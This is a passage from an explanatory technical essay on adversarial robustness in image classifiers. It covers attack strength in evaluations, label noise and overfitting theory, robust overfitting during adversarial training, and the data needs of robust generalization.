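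The results also show that FGSM misses some adversarial examples. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. But the DenseNet's measured accuracy rose from 5.58% at a budget of 0.08 to 5.90% at 0.10. If there were 5,000 images, FGSM failed at the larger budget on at least 16 images where it had succeeded at the smaller one. Its single step is too long for the gradient at the starting point to predict the effect well.

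The DenseNet's lead may therefore show only that its loss curves more, which makes one long step less effective. Mądry and colleagues' results suggest that a better attack would lower its accuracy. Their two networks kept around 30% accuracy under FGSM, but less than 4% under PGD.

### Transformers and image-text models

Newer designs have made classifiers more accurate, and some also appear more robust. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet models in *Beyond Accuracy* and found a positive rank correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness. The adversarially trained models in their sample were less accurate but more robust than their normally trained counterparts, so including them would tend to weaken a positive correlation rather than create one.

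The robustness score combines FGSM with 10 steps of PGD, both at 8/255:

$$\text{score}=\sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{FGSM}}}{A}\times\frac{A_{\text{PGD}}}{A}},$$

where $A$ is clean accuracy and the other two are accuracies under attack. Because of the FGSM term, a model can get a noticeable score while PGD defeats it almost completely. Mądry and colleagues' two networks would score 0.05 and 0.11, so the wide one would look more than twice as robust, although its PGD accuracy is only 3.5%.

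Hesse and colleagues also compared matched groups of models. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet. Image-text models learn from captioned images and classify an image by finding the class name that best matches it.

| Comparison | Mean accuracy | Mean robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks → transformers | 81% → 81% | 0.11 → 0.20 |
| Transformers: ImageNet → ImageNet-21k | 81% → 84% | 0.21 → 0.17 |
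| Supervised → self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 81% → 84% | 0.16 → 0.24 |
| Standard models → image-text models | 81% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| Standard recipe → 600-epoch "A1" recipe | 79% → 80% | 0.12 → 0.47 |

A 3-point increase in accuracy accompanied a higher robustness score in one comparison and a lower one in another. Transformers scored higher than convolutional networks at the same accuracy, though the difference was not statistically significant. The overall correlation between accuracy and robustness therefore doesn't mean that making a particular model more accurate will make it more robust.

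The A1 result is the most surprising. The recipe uses long training, heavy augmentation and a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, but no adversarial examples. It still scores 0.47, close to the 0.52 that Hesse and colleagues report for a group of adversarially trained models. They suggest that the recipe moves the decision boundary further from the images.

However, their attacks use the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which may work poorly against networks trained with a different loss. The A1 models also kept only 6% of their accuracy on images with common corruptions such as JPEG compression, compared with 50% for the standard models. This is odd for networks with unusually wide margins. Hesse and colleagues report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall, but the models could rank in much the same order under AutoAttack even if their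 scores were far lower.

Results for CLIP, a widely used image-text model, show how much the choice of attack matters. In Hesse and colleagues' tests, a large CLIP model and a ResNet-50 both had 76% accuracy, but CLIP scored 0.32 and the ResNet 0.03. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that under AutoAttack, CLIP without any defence had a robust accuracy of 0.00% on ImageNet and on nine of the 14 other datasets, and averaged 2.69% over all 15. The two tests may have used different versions of CLIP and different attack budgets, but AutoAttack's greater strength probably explains most of the contrast.

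*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP models are much stronger with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so a model tested at 16-bit precision can look more robust than it is.

The ranking of models can also depend on the type of image change, even among changes other than small perturbations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with different training data but the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the differences between them. Changes of hue fooled one model 10.8% of the time and another 11.5%. With corrupted images, the order reversed, to 19.3% for the first and 13.2% for the second.

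### A 2026 comparison of fine-tuned networks

Many people build a classifier by fine-tuning a network already trained on ImageNet, which means they continue training it on their own images. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a MobileNetV2 on four datasets, then tested each network with random noise, FGSM and PGD at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. They conclude that the ResNet held up well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the MobileNet on MNIST.

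For CIFAR-10, they report the lowest and highest accuracy across the budgets:

| | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.4% | 88.4% | 86.2% |
| Random noise | 40.3–51.2% | 17.2–50.8% | 32.7–43.1% |
| FGSM | 23.0–48.2% | 17.7–50.8% | 12.9–36.8% |
| PGD | 23.2–49.4% | 17.6–48.7% | 14.4–41.7% |

At first sight, the most accurate network is also the most robust. But these numbers fail several basic checks.

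PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM, but here it lowered the ResNet's accuracy no more than FGSM did, and the MobileNet's less. On MNIST, the MobileNet's lowest accuracy was 10.2% under FGSM but 69.6% under PGD. Random noise, which is normally far weaker than either attack, lowered the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly more than both. The paper gives neither the number of PGD steps nor the step size, so readers cannot tell whether the settings allowed the attack to work.

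If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget, 0.5, lets an attacker turn every pixel the same middle grey. All images then look identical, so no classifier can get more than 10% right on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. The ResNet's lowest accuracy under PGD was 23.2%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the images. If John and Behmanush instead applied the budget after rescaling the pixels, as Sen and Dasgupta seem to have done, the 10% limit would not apply, but 0.5 would still be several times the usual budget.

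The smallest budget limits random noise to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, which should change almost nothing. But the ResNet's highest accuracy under noise, at any budget, was 51.2%, some 41 points below its clean accuracy. Something other than the noise must have caused most of that drop. The program may have prepared the images differently for the attacks than for the clean test, for example in how it resized or rescaled them.

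The DenseNet's results for CIFAR-100 and SVHN are also identical under random noise and FGSM, to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

The study therefore gives no reliable evidence that one of these networks is more robust than another, or that robustness correlates with accuracy after fine-tuning. A useful rerun would first confirm that accuracy at a perturbation budget of zero equals clean accuracy, then apply AutoAttack at 8/255 and at several smaller budgets.

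## Whether overfitting makes a classifier easier to attack

Test accuracy is a poor guide to how hard an ordinarily trained network is to attack. The generalization gap could be a better one, because a network that memorizes its training images may have a decision boundary that passes close to many other images. However, networks with large and small gaps usually differ in other ways, such as design, training time or test accuracy, so even if networks with larger gaps turned out to be more vulnerable, the gap might not be the cause.

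### How a wrong label can create a weak spot

Overfitting most clearly makes a classifier easier to attack when some training labels are wrong. Suppose a network fits a training picture of a cat labelled "dog". It then classifies that picture as a dog, and probably does the same for images in a small region around it. Test images almost never fall inside this region, so test accuracy hardly changes, but an attacker can slightly alter a nearby cat picture so that it does. If there are enough mislabelled images, most test images may be close enough to such a region to be attacked this way.

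Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?*, prove a theorem about this. They assume that $K$ balls of radius $\rho$ together contain at least a share $c_1$ of all images, that each ball contains at least a share $c_2/K$, and that all images in a ball have the same true label. Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$. If the number of training images is at least

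$$m\ge\frac{K}{\eta\,c_2}\ln\frac{K}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all $m$ labels has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ for a perturbation budget of $2\rho$. (The adversarial error is 100% minus robust accuracy.)

The proof is short. A random training image lands in a given ball and has a wrong label with probability at least $\eta c_2/K$. The probability that none of the $m$ images does so is at most

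$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta c_2}{K}\Big)^m\le e^{-m\eta c_2/K}\le\frac{\delta}{K}.$$

By a union bound over the $K$ balls, the probability that at least one ball lacks a mislabelled training image is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ball contains a mislabelled training image, which the classifier gets wrong. Two points in the same ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so an attacker can turn any image in a ball into that mislabelled image with a change of at most $2\rho$.

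For example, suppose 1,000 separate, equally likely balls contain 90% of all images, and 5% of the labels are wrong. With 50,000 training images, each ball contains 2.25 mislabelled ones on average, and about 90% of the balls contain at least one. If a classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones, an attacker can then fool it on about 80% of all images. The classifier could still have 100% test accuracy, because it only has to be wrong on the mislabelled training images.

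### Training on noisy MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels

Sanyal and colleagues first tested this on a toy problem in which each example was one of two MNIST images, a 0 or a 1, with random noise added to its pixels. They flipped some of the labels in a training set of 4,000 examples, trained a small network on it, and attacked the network with 400 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 64/255.

With little pixel noise (a variance of 0.1), examples of the same digit were so similar that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With a variance of 0.5, the network fitted every label. Its test error rose with the share of wrong labels, and its adversarial error rose more. The results at a variance of 0.3 are good evidence for the mechanism because test error stayed very low even after the network began to fit wrong labels, while adversarial error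 increased rapidly.

The timing is also consistent with overfitting making the network easier to attack. The attack found far fewer adversarial examples after 20 training iterations, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, than after 160, when it had fitted both.

The researchers then gave random labels to part of the full MNIST training set, and did the same with CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-19. As the share of random labels grew, adversarial error rose sharply and test error much more slowly. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) gives approximate values for the DenseNet, whose adversarial error reached 80% at a budget of about 0.004 with 10% random labels and at only 0.001 with 70%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the larger budget is about one brightness level out of 255. Some of the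 80% is ordinary test error, probably a much larger part with 70% random labels than with 10%.

### Why the wrong labels alone do not explain this

The theorem assumes that most images lie in a fairly small number of balls, and it is unclear whether real images do. Paleka and Sanyal prove a version without this assumption, but it requires far more data. By their rough estimate, this version could explain the MNIST results only if the training set had about $10^{784}$ images, and the actual training set had about 50,000.

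No theorem that covers every possible classifier can do much better. Paleka and Sanyal describe a task in which the examples lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. For large $d$, a classifier can fit $1.01^d$ noisy examples and still be robust to almost all small perturbations. Points on the sphere are so far apart that if the classifier is wrong only in a tiny region around each mislabelled example, small perturbations move almost no other points into those regions. With $d=3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion.

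Real networks must therefore be fitting wrong labels in a more harmful way than necessary. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate one possibility with data that lie on a line in a plane. A classifier could fit a mislabelled point with a T-shaped region whose narrow stem touches the line only at that point and whose wide bar runs just above the line. The classifier still labels the points below the bar correctly, but a small upward push moves them into the wrong region. Paleka and Sanyal don't present this as an exact account of neural networks.

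The kind of label error also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks to fit CIFAR-10 labels chosen by majority vote among three human annotators. About 9% of these labels were wrong. The networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, but networks trained with the same share of random errors were less robust.

A likely reason is that people mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours. Suppose half of all images fall into 100 common clusters and half into 10,000 rare ones, and an attacker can move an image anywhere within its cluster. With 10,000 training images and 5% of labels wrong at random, nearly every common cluster contains a mislabelled image, and about 47% of all images are open to attack. If all 500 errors fall in rare clusters instead, they affect at most 500 clusters, which hold 2.5% of all images.

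Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to be the main reason ordinary networks are vulnerable. Networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels already have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. Sanyal and colleagues agree that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

### The cost of fitting rare images

Fitting rare images with correct labels might also narrow the margins. In a two-dimensional experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, the data lay in circles of different sizes, and all the points in a circle had the same label. Networks with ordinary training classified every circle correctly but had very small margins around many of them. Adversarially trained networks misclassified some small circles but had larger margins around the big ones. Fitting the small circles may not have caused the narrow margins, since adversarial training also widens margins directly.

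Sanyal and colleagues argue that adversarial training avoids fitting wrong labels. In one experiment, they gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set. An ordinary network fitted all the labels, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were wrong. But if they used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, since a tenth of the random ones would be right by chance, so the adversarially trained network still fitted more than 85% of the wrong labels.

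### An experiment in which overfitting seemed to help

Pedraza, Déniz and Bueno (2021), in *On the Relationship between Generalization and Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, reached the opposite conclusion, that overfitting makes networks more robust. A plausible argument for this is that an adversarial version of a training image is close to the original, so a network that fits the original very firmly might classify both correctly. With enough training images, the same would apply to new images.

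One study trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, which has 5,000 training images, each larger than those in CIFAR-10. In one set of runs, validation accuracy rose throughout the 35 epochs. The other set used a higher learning rate to cause harmful overfitting. In these runs, training accuracy reached 90% to 100%, but validation accuracy usually peaked between the 5th and 10th epochs and then fell. The models were attacked with FGSM, PGD and C&W. The success rate of C&W kept rising in the first set but levelled off at around 50% to 60% in the overfitting runs.

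However, Pedraza and colleagues made adversarial examples only for the network with the best validation accuracy, then tested them on the networks from all other epochs. In the normal runs, the best network was usually the last, so the attack worked better on later networks because they were closer to the one it was made for. In the overfitting runs, the best network came early, and later networks grew less like it. This would produce the reported pattern even if overfitting had no effect on robustness.

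C&W examples are particularly sensitive to such changes because they barely cross the decision boundary of the network they were made for, so a small shift in the boundary can make them correctly classified again. FGSM and PGD fooled the networks consistently in both sets of runs, but they used a perturbation budget of 0.3 (about 77/255), nearly ten times the usual one.

Vanishing gradients cannot easily explain the C&W result, because the researchers made the adversarial examples before most of the overfitting happened. But inflated confidence might explain another of their results. The CLEVER score estimates the margin by dividing the correct class's lead over a rival by the steepest slope of that lead found near the image. On STL-10, the score was between 0.4 and 1.0 in the normal runs and rose from 1.0 to 5.0 late in the overfitting runs.

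If the lead is a difference in raw scores, multiplying all the scores by a constant cancels out. If it is a difference in probabilities, it does not. With two classes and a raw lead of $z$, the estimate at the image changes from

$$\frac{z}{\|\nabla z\|}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{\sinh z}{\|\nabla z\|}.$$

For $z=1$ and a slope of 1, the estimate from scores is 1 and the estimate from probabilities is about 1.2. Multiplying the scores by ten does not move the boundary or change the first estimate, but it increases the second to about 1,100. CLEVER also uses random points near the image, which may reduce the effect. The paper does not state whether it used scores or probabilities.

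The experiment does not show that overfitting makes a network more robust, because its other measurements give that claim little support. The smallest FGSM perturbation that fooled the network stayed roughly constant, rising only slightly. The average steepness of the loss peaked at about 1.4 in the normal runs and reached between 2 and 9 in the overfitting runs, which if anything suggests that overfitting makes a network more vulnerable. Attacking each epoch's network directly would be a much better test.

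### Adversarial examples on and off the data manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) instead kept the network the same and varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. They distinguish adversarial examples by whether they lie on the data manifold, the set of images that could occur naturally. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so this set is a thin surface within the space of all images.

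One of their datasets, FONTS, makes the manifold exactly known. A program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, and shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter according to a list of numbers $z$. To attack a letter without leaving the manifold, the researchers changed $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le 0.3}L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),y\big),$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is the drawing program. The attack might rotate an "A" slightly, for example, but the result is still a natural picture of an "A". For handwritten characters, clothes and faces, they trained a separate image generator for each class to take the place of the drawing program. The changes were then ones such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

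Ordinary attacks change pixels directly. Stutz and colleagues made adversarial examples this way from FONTS and looked for the closest image on the manifold to each one. It was almost always the original letter, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold.

More training data lowered both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack. This makes sense because an on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have been in the test set, so it is a generalization error found by deliberate search. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed with test error, except in adversarially trained networks.

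More training images usually narrow the generalization gap, so these results suggest that the gap has little effect on vulnerability to ordinary attacks. The ordinary attack had a large budget of 0.3, and a success rate near 100% could have hidden real differences. But the researchers found the same pattern on the face images when they measured the average perturbation size instead of success rate, and also with other attacks and network designs.

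Two limitations remain. The networks trained for 20 epochs in batches of 100, so a network trained on 250 images had only about 50 training steps, compared with 8,000 for one trained on 40,000 images. The effects of the accuracy gap and training length could therefore have cancelled out. The FONTS labels are correct by construction, so the experiment does not test the harm from fitting wrong labels.

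Su and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks were easier to attack, but they compared different designs. Stutz and colleagues argue that this explains the disagreement, because designs can differ in both accuracy and robustness even if improving any one design's accuracy with more data does not make it less robust.

### Predicting the gap from margins

If overfitting moves the decision boundary closer to images, networks with larger gaps between training and test accuracy should have smaller margins. Researchers have tested this in reverse, using margins on training images to predict the gap.

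*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) describes an influential method that Yiding Jiang and colleagues published in 2018. The method predicts the gap between training and test accuracy from margins at hidden layers. A margin here is the distance that a layer's output would have to move before the network's answer changed. Jiang and colleagues measured margins at three equally spaced layers, divided them by how much each layer's output varied, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the gap from a summary of the margins.

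Mouton and colleagues asked whether margins in the input image can do the same. They estimated the $\ell_2$ margin between the correct class $i$ and a rival $j$ from their scores $f_i$ and $f_j$:

$$d(x)=\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|_2}.$$

They also measured a "constrained margin", which allows changes only in the directions in which the training images vary most. They found these directions with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, and kept only the first 3 to 8. To calculate the constrained margin, they replaced the gradient in the formula with its component along these directions, moved the image a little, and repeated the calculation until the distance settled.

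The researchers used 550 networks, in eight groups, from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization. For each network, they averaged the margins of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. The table gives the Kendall rank correlation between these averages and test accuracy. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Constrained margin | Ordinary input margin | Margin at first hidden layer |
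|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, batch normalization | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| **Average** | **0.66** | **0.24** | **0.51** |

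An average correlation of 0.66 means that constrained margins put about 83% of pairs of networks in the right order, compared with 62% for ordinary input margins and 50% for guessing. The competition's own score corrects for the influence of individual training settings. On the competition's four held-out groups, constrained margins scored 27.0, and the best earlier method in the comparison scored 23.6.

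Resistance to $\ell_2$ attacks depends on ordinary input margins, which were only weakly related to generalization. In two groups, networks with larger margins tended to generalize slightly worse. The constrained margins were more closely related to generalization because they ignore directions in which natural images hardly vary, which fits the distinction that Stutz and colleagues draw. Margins were much smaller along directions ranked roughly 100th to 1,000th by variance, and Mouton and colleagues suggest that these directions account for some of the vulnerability of modern networks.

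These results are limited evidence about overfitting. The formula only approximates the margin, and the researchers measured margins on training images, while attacks usually target test images. All the networks had a training loss close to zero, so ranking them by gap was practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy. The experiment therefore cannot separate an effect of the gap from an effect of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, constrained margin was clearly related to test accuracy among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the relationship differed between the two depths.

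### How to isolate the effect of the gap

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey, describe the risk from adversarial attacks as "not obviously related" to memorization. A direct test would compare networks that have the same design and test accuracy but different training accuracies. Here is an invented example:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 94% | 100% |
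| Test accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Gap | 2 points | 8 points |
| Robust test accuracy at 1/255 | 40% | 25% |

Network B has the larger gap and is less robust, but that alone would not show that the gap makes it less robust. If augmentation gave network A its smaller gap, it might also have widened that network's margins directly. The researchers would have to change the gap in several other ways, such as with weight decay or a different number of training images, while keeping test accuracy at 92%. If the networks with larger gaps were less robust every time, the gap or the memorization behind it would be a likely cause. If the result depended on how they changed the gap, the training method would be a better explanation.

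The researchers would also need to attack each network directly, using a strong attack with several small perturbation limits, since at a limit of 8/255 robust accuracy would probably be close to zero for all of them. They should run the comparison with clean labels and again with some labels replaced at random, because the results of Sanyal and colleagues suggest that fitting random labels is especially harmful.

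The gap between training and test accuracy cannot be a general measure of robustness, because adversarial training usually makes a large difference to robustness but can leave the gap almost unchanged. Sanyal and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training at $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.25 and 1.0. The networks' test accuracies were 95.3%, 92.8% and 81.6%, but their gaps were 4.7, 4.5 and 4.4 points.

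## Accuracy and overfitting under adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network much harder to attack and can leave the gap between its training and test accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. The gap in robust accuracy can be ten times as large as the gap in clean accuracy. Some adversarially trained networks withstand nearly every attack on their training images but only about half of the attacks on new images. Their robustness on new images tends to decline late in training, even when their clean accuracy does not.

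### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum adjusts the network to resist it. The training program approximates the maximum with PGD. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the program attacks each image in a batch of 128 with 10 PGD steps of 2/255, keeping the total perturbation within 8/255. It then updates the parameters once to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

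The next time an image comes up, the program computes a new attack on it, because the network has changed. Each update requires about 11 gradient computations instead of one, so training takes roughly 11 times as long.

### Robust error rises late in training

Rice and colleagues measured robust test error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, throughout adversarial training. In this table, the best epoch is the one with the lowest robust test error, and the figures for the end of training are averages over the last five epochs. All perturbation budgets use the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

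| Images and budget | Robust test error, best epoch | Robust test error, end | Clean test error, best epoch | Clean test error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust error rose by 8.2 points after the best epoch, while clean error fell by half a point. The same happened on SVHN and CIFAR-100. Someone looking only at clean test accuracy would have concluded that the extra training helped.

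The ImageNet figures are less precise. Rice and colleagues started with a published network that had a robust error of 66.4% and trained it further. Its robust error had a standard deviation of about 9 points over the last five epochs, but that variation is too small to explain an increase of 22.8 points.

The robust training error continued to fall while the robust test error rose. Rice and colleagues plot the training error without giving its value, but other groups have measured it on similar networks. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports almost 100% robust training accuracy for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues had about 93%. If Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images about as well, its robust training error was between 0% and 7% at the end, and its robust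 generalization gap (robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy) was 44 to 51 points.

The rise in robust test error seems to be linked to the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate was divided by ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust test error dropped sharply just after the first cut, then climbed for most of the remaining training. Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the climb, and the best epoch had a higher robust test error. On SVHN, where training began with a lower learning rate, the climb started before any cut.

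Robust overfitting is different from "catastrophic overfitting", which can occur when the training attack is a single FGSM step. In that case, the network learns to resist FGSM but not stronger attacks, so running PGD on the training images reveals the problem. Robust overfitting doesn't show up on the training images, because the network does resist the attack there.

### Why early stopping matched newer methods

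By 2020, researchers had published several methods that seemed to improve on plain adversarial training. One was TRADES, which penalizes the network when a perturbation changes its output. Its reported robust error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 43.4%. Rice and colleagues trained the same wide ResNet design with plain adversarial training, used the checkpoint from the best epoch, and got 42.3% under the same 20-step attack.

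Much of TRADES' apparent advantage over plain adversarial training came from stopping training early. Its published code stopped training after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, when robust error is near its lowest. Earlier comparisons were therefore in effect between an early-stopped network and an overfitted one. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%, close to the 51.4% of plain adversarial training.

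Choosing the best epoch by its test error leaks information about the test set, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and held out 1,000 training images to choose the epoch. The chosen network had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the network with the lowest robust test error, so a small validation set was enough to choose a good epoch.

They also tried other remedies on the ResNet-18. The $\ell_1$ penalty discourages large parameters, and cutout hides a random square of each training image. For the last row, an ordinary classifier labelled 500,000 additional images.

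| Remedy | Robust test error, best epoch | Robust test error, end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Additional images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Without early stopping, none of these methods beat early stopping alone. Combining a method with early stopping helped noticeably only when the method used the additional images, which lowered the best robust error by 6.5 points. With those images, robust error no longer climbed steadily, but it fluctuated by almost 10 points between epochs, so the choice of epoch still mattered.

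In ordinary training with clean labels, test accuracy usually keeps improving until close to the last epoch, so early stopping gains little. Larger networks help in both ordinary and adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their adversarially trained wide ResNet, its robust error fell from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best epoch and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end. More capacity and more training both improve the fit to the training set, but here only more training raised robust error. Double descent across network sizes therefore cannot explain robust overfitting.

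### Robust accuracy can require more images

One explanation for the large robust gap is that the training sets are too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that this can happen even in a very simple task. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has $d$ values drawn from

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\sigma^2I).$$

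Schmidt and colleagues show that one labeled example $(x, y)$ can be enough for 99% accuracy when the unknown mean $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt d$ and the noise $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. The classifier multiplies the example by its label to get the weights $w=yx$, then labels each new example $x'$ with the sign of $w\cdot x'$.

Suppose each input has 10,000 values, each entry of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma=5$. A new example from class +1 gets an average score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right about 99.99% of the time. But its weights are mostly noise. Their absolute values add up to about 40,700, so an attacker who changes each input value by 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,300. The average score then falls to about −10,300, and the classifier gets almost every example wrong.

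More examples make the weights less noisy. If the classifier averages ten labelled examples, the average score is still 10,000, but the absolute values of the weights add up to only about 15,000. The same attack lowers the score by 7,500. The score's standard deviation is about 940, so the classifier is right about 99% of the time even under attack. The extra nine examples barely change its clean accuracy, which was already almost perfect.

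For the range of budgets they study, Schmidt and colleagues show that averaging works once the number of examples $n$ is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. They also prove that if $\sigma$ is a suitable constant times $d^{1/4}$ and

$$n\le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

any learning method has an expected robust error of at least $\frac12(1-\frac1d)$, which is practically the same as guessing. For a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy therefore grows roughly with $\sqrt d$, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

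The proof treats $\theta^*$ as random, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\theta^*$ is some vector $\bar z$, whose entries have a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}.$$

Based on those examples alone, new members of class +1 appear to come from a normal distribution centred on $\bar z$, and new members of class −1 from one with the same spread centred on $-\bar z$. If no entry of $\bar z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, an attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1. Both distributions are then centred on zero, and the training data cannot help to distinguish them. With more examples, the entries of $\bar z$ grow until they are too large for the attacker to cancel. More data can therefore solve this problem, unlike the one in the task of Tsipras and colleagues,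 where no classifier can be both accurate and robust, even if it is built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Schmidt and colleagues also adversarially trained networks on real images. On MNIST, a network had about 90% robust test accuracy, and its training and test curves stayed close together. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet fitted its training images even under attack, but its robust test accuracy was only 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalize was specific to robustness.

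MNIST may be easier because its pixels are nearly all black or white. In a second theoretical task, every value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class only slightly more often than not. Rounding each value back to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that does this again needs only one example for robust accuracy. Adding a similar thresholding layer to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of training images they needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours cannot be rounded this way without losing information.

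The researchers then trained on random subsets of each dataset. Networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on clean images. The results were clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. As the training set grew, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

These results are good evidence that a shortage of data contributes to the robust gap, and Rice and colleagues' results with additional images support this. But the theorem compares training sets of different sizes, not different stages of training on the same set, so it does not explain why robust test accuracy rises and then falls during training.

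### Memorized labels and the late decline

Dong and colleagues adversarially trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, repeating what Zhang and colleagues had done with ordinary training. TRADES reached almost 100% robust training accuracy, so the networks had enough capacity to memorize a random label for an image and for all the perturbed versions that the attack found. Plain adversarial training did not fit the random labels. Dong and colleagues attribute this to gradients that change abruptly after small changes to the parameters. TRADES avoids the problem because the network first memorizes the unperturbed images. When the researchers started with the ordinary loss and gradually introduced the adversarial one, plain adversarial training also fitted the random labels.

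One proposed explanation for robust overfitting is that the training labels assign too much probability to a single class. Training normally uses one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 100%. This may be too high for images close to the decision boundary, because their perturbed versions may be ambiguous. A one-hot label then acts like a wrong label, even though the original image is labelled correctly. Late in training, the network memorizes these cases and becomes less robust on other images.

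Dong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that robust overfitting did not occur with small perturbation budgets, for which one-hot labels are more appropriate. The second is that the same training images were difficult for different networks. When they ranked the images by loss under attack, the rankings from two separately trained networks had a rank correlation of 0.85, which means that about 92% of pairs were in the same order in both.

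Their remedy keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions for each training image, updated once per epoch:

$$p_i\leftarrow 0.9\,p_i+0.1\,f_\theta(x_i).$$

Training then adds a penalty of $w\|f_\theta(x_i')-\hat p_i\|^2$ to the loss, where $x_i'$ is the perturbed image, $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1, and $w$ rises to 30. If the network has been unsure about an image, the penalty discourages it from becoming very confident. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, from the best epoch to the last:

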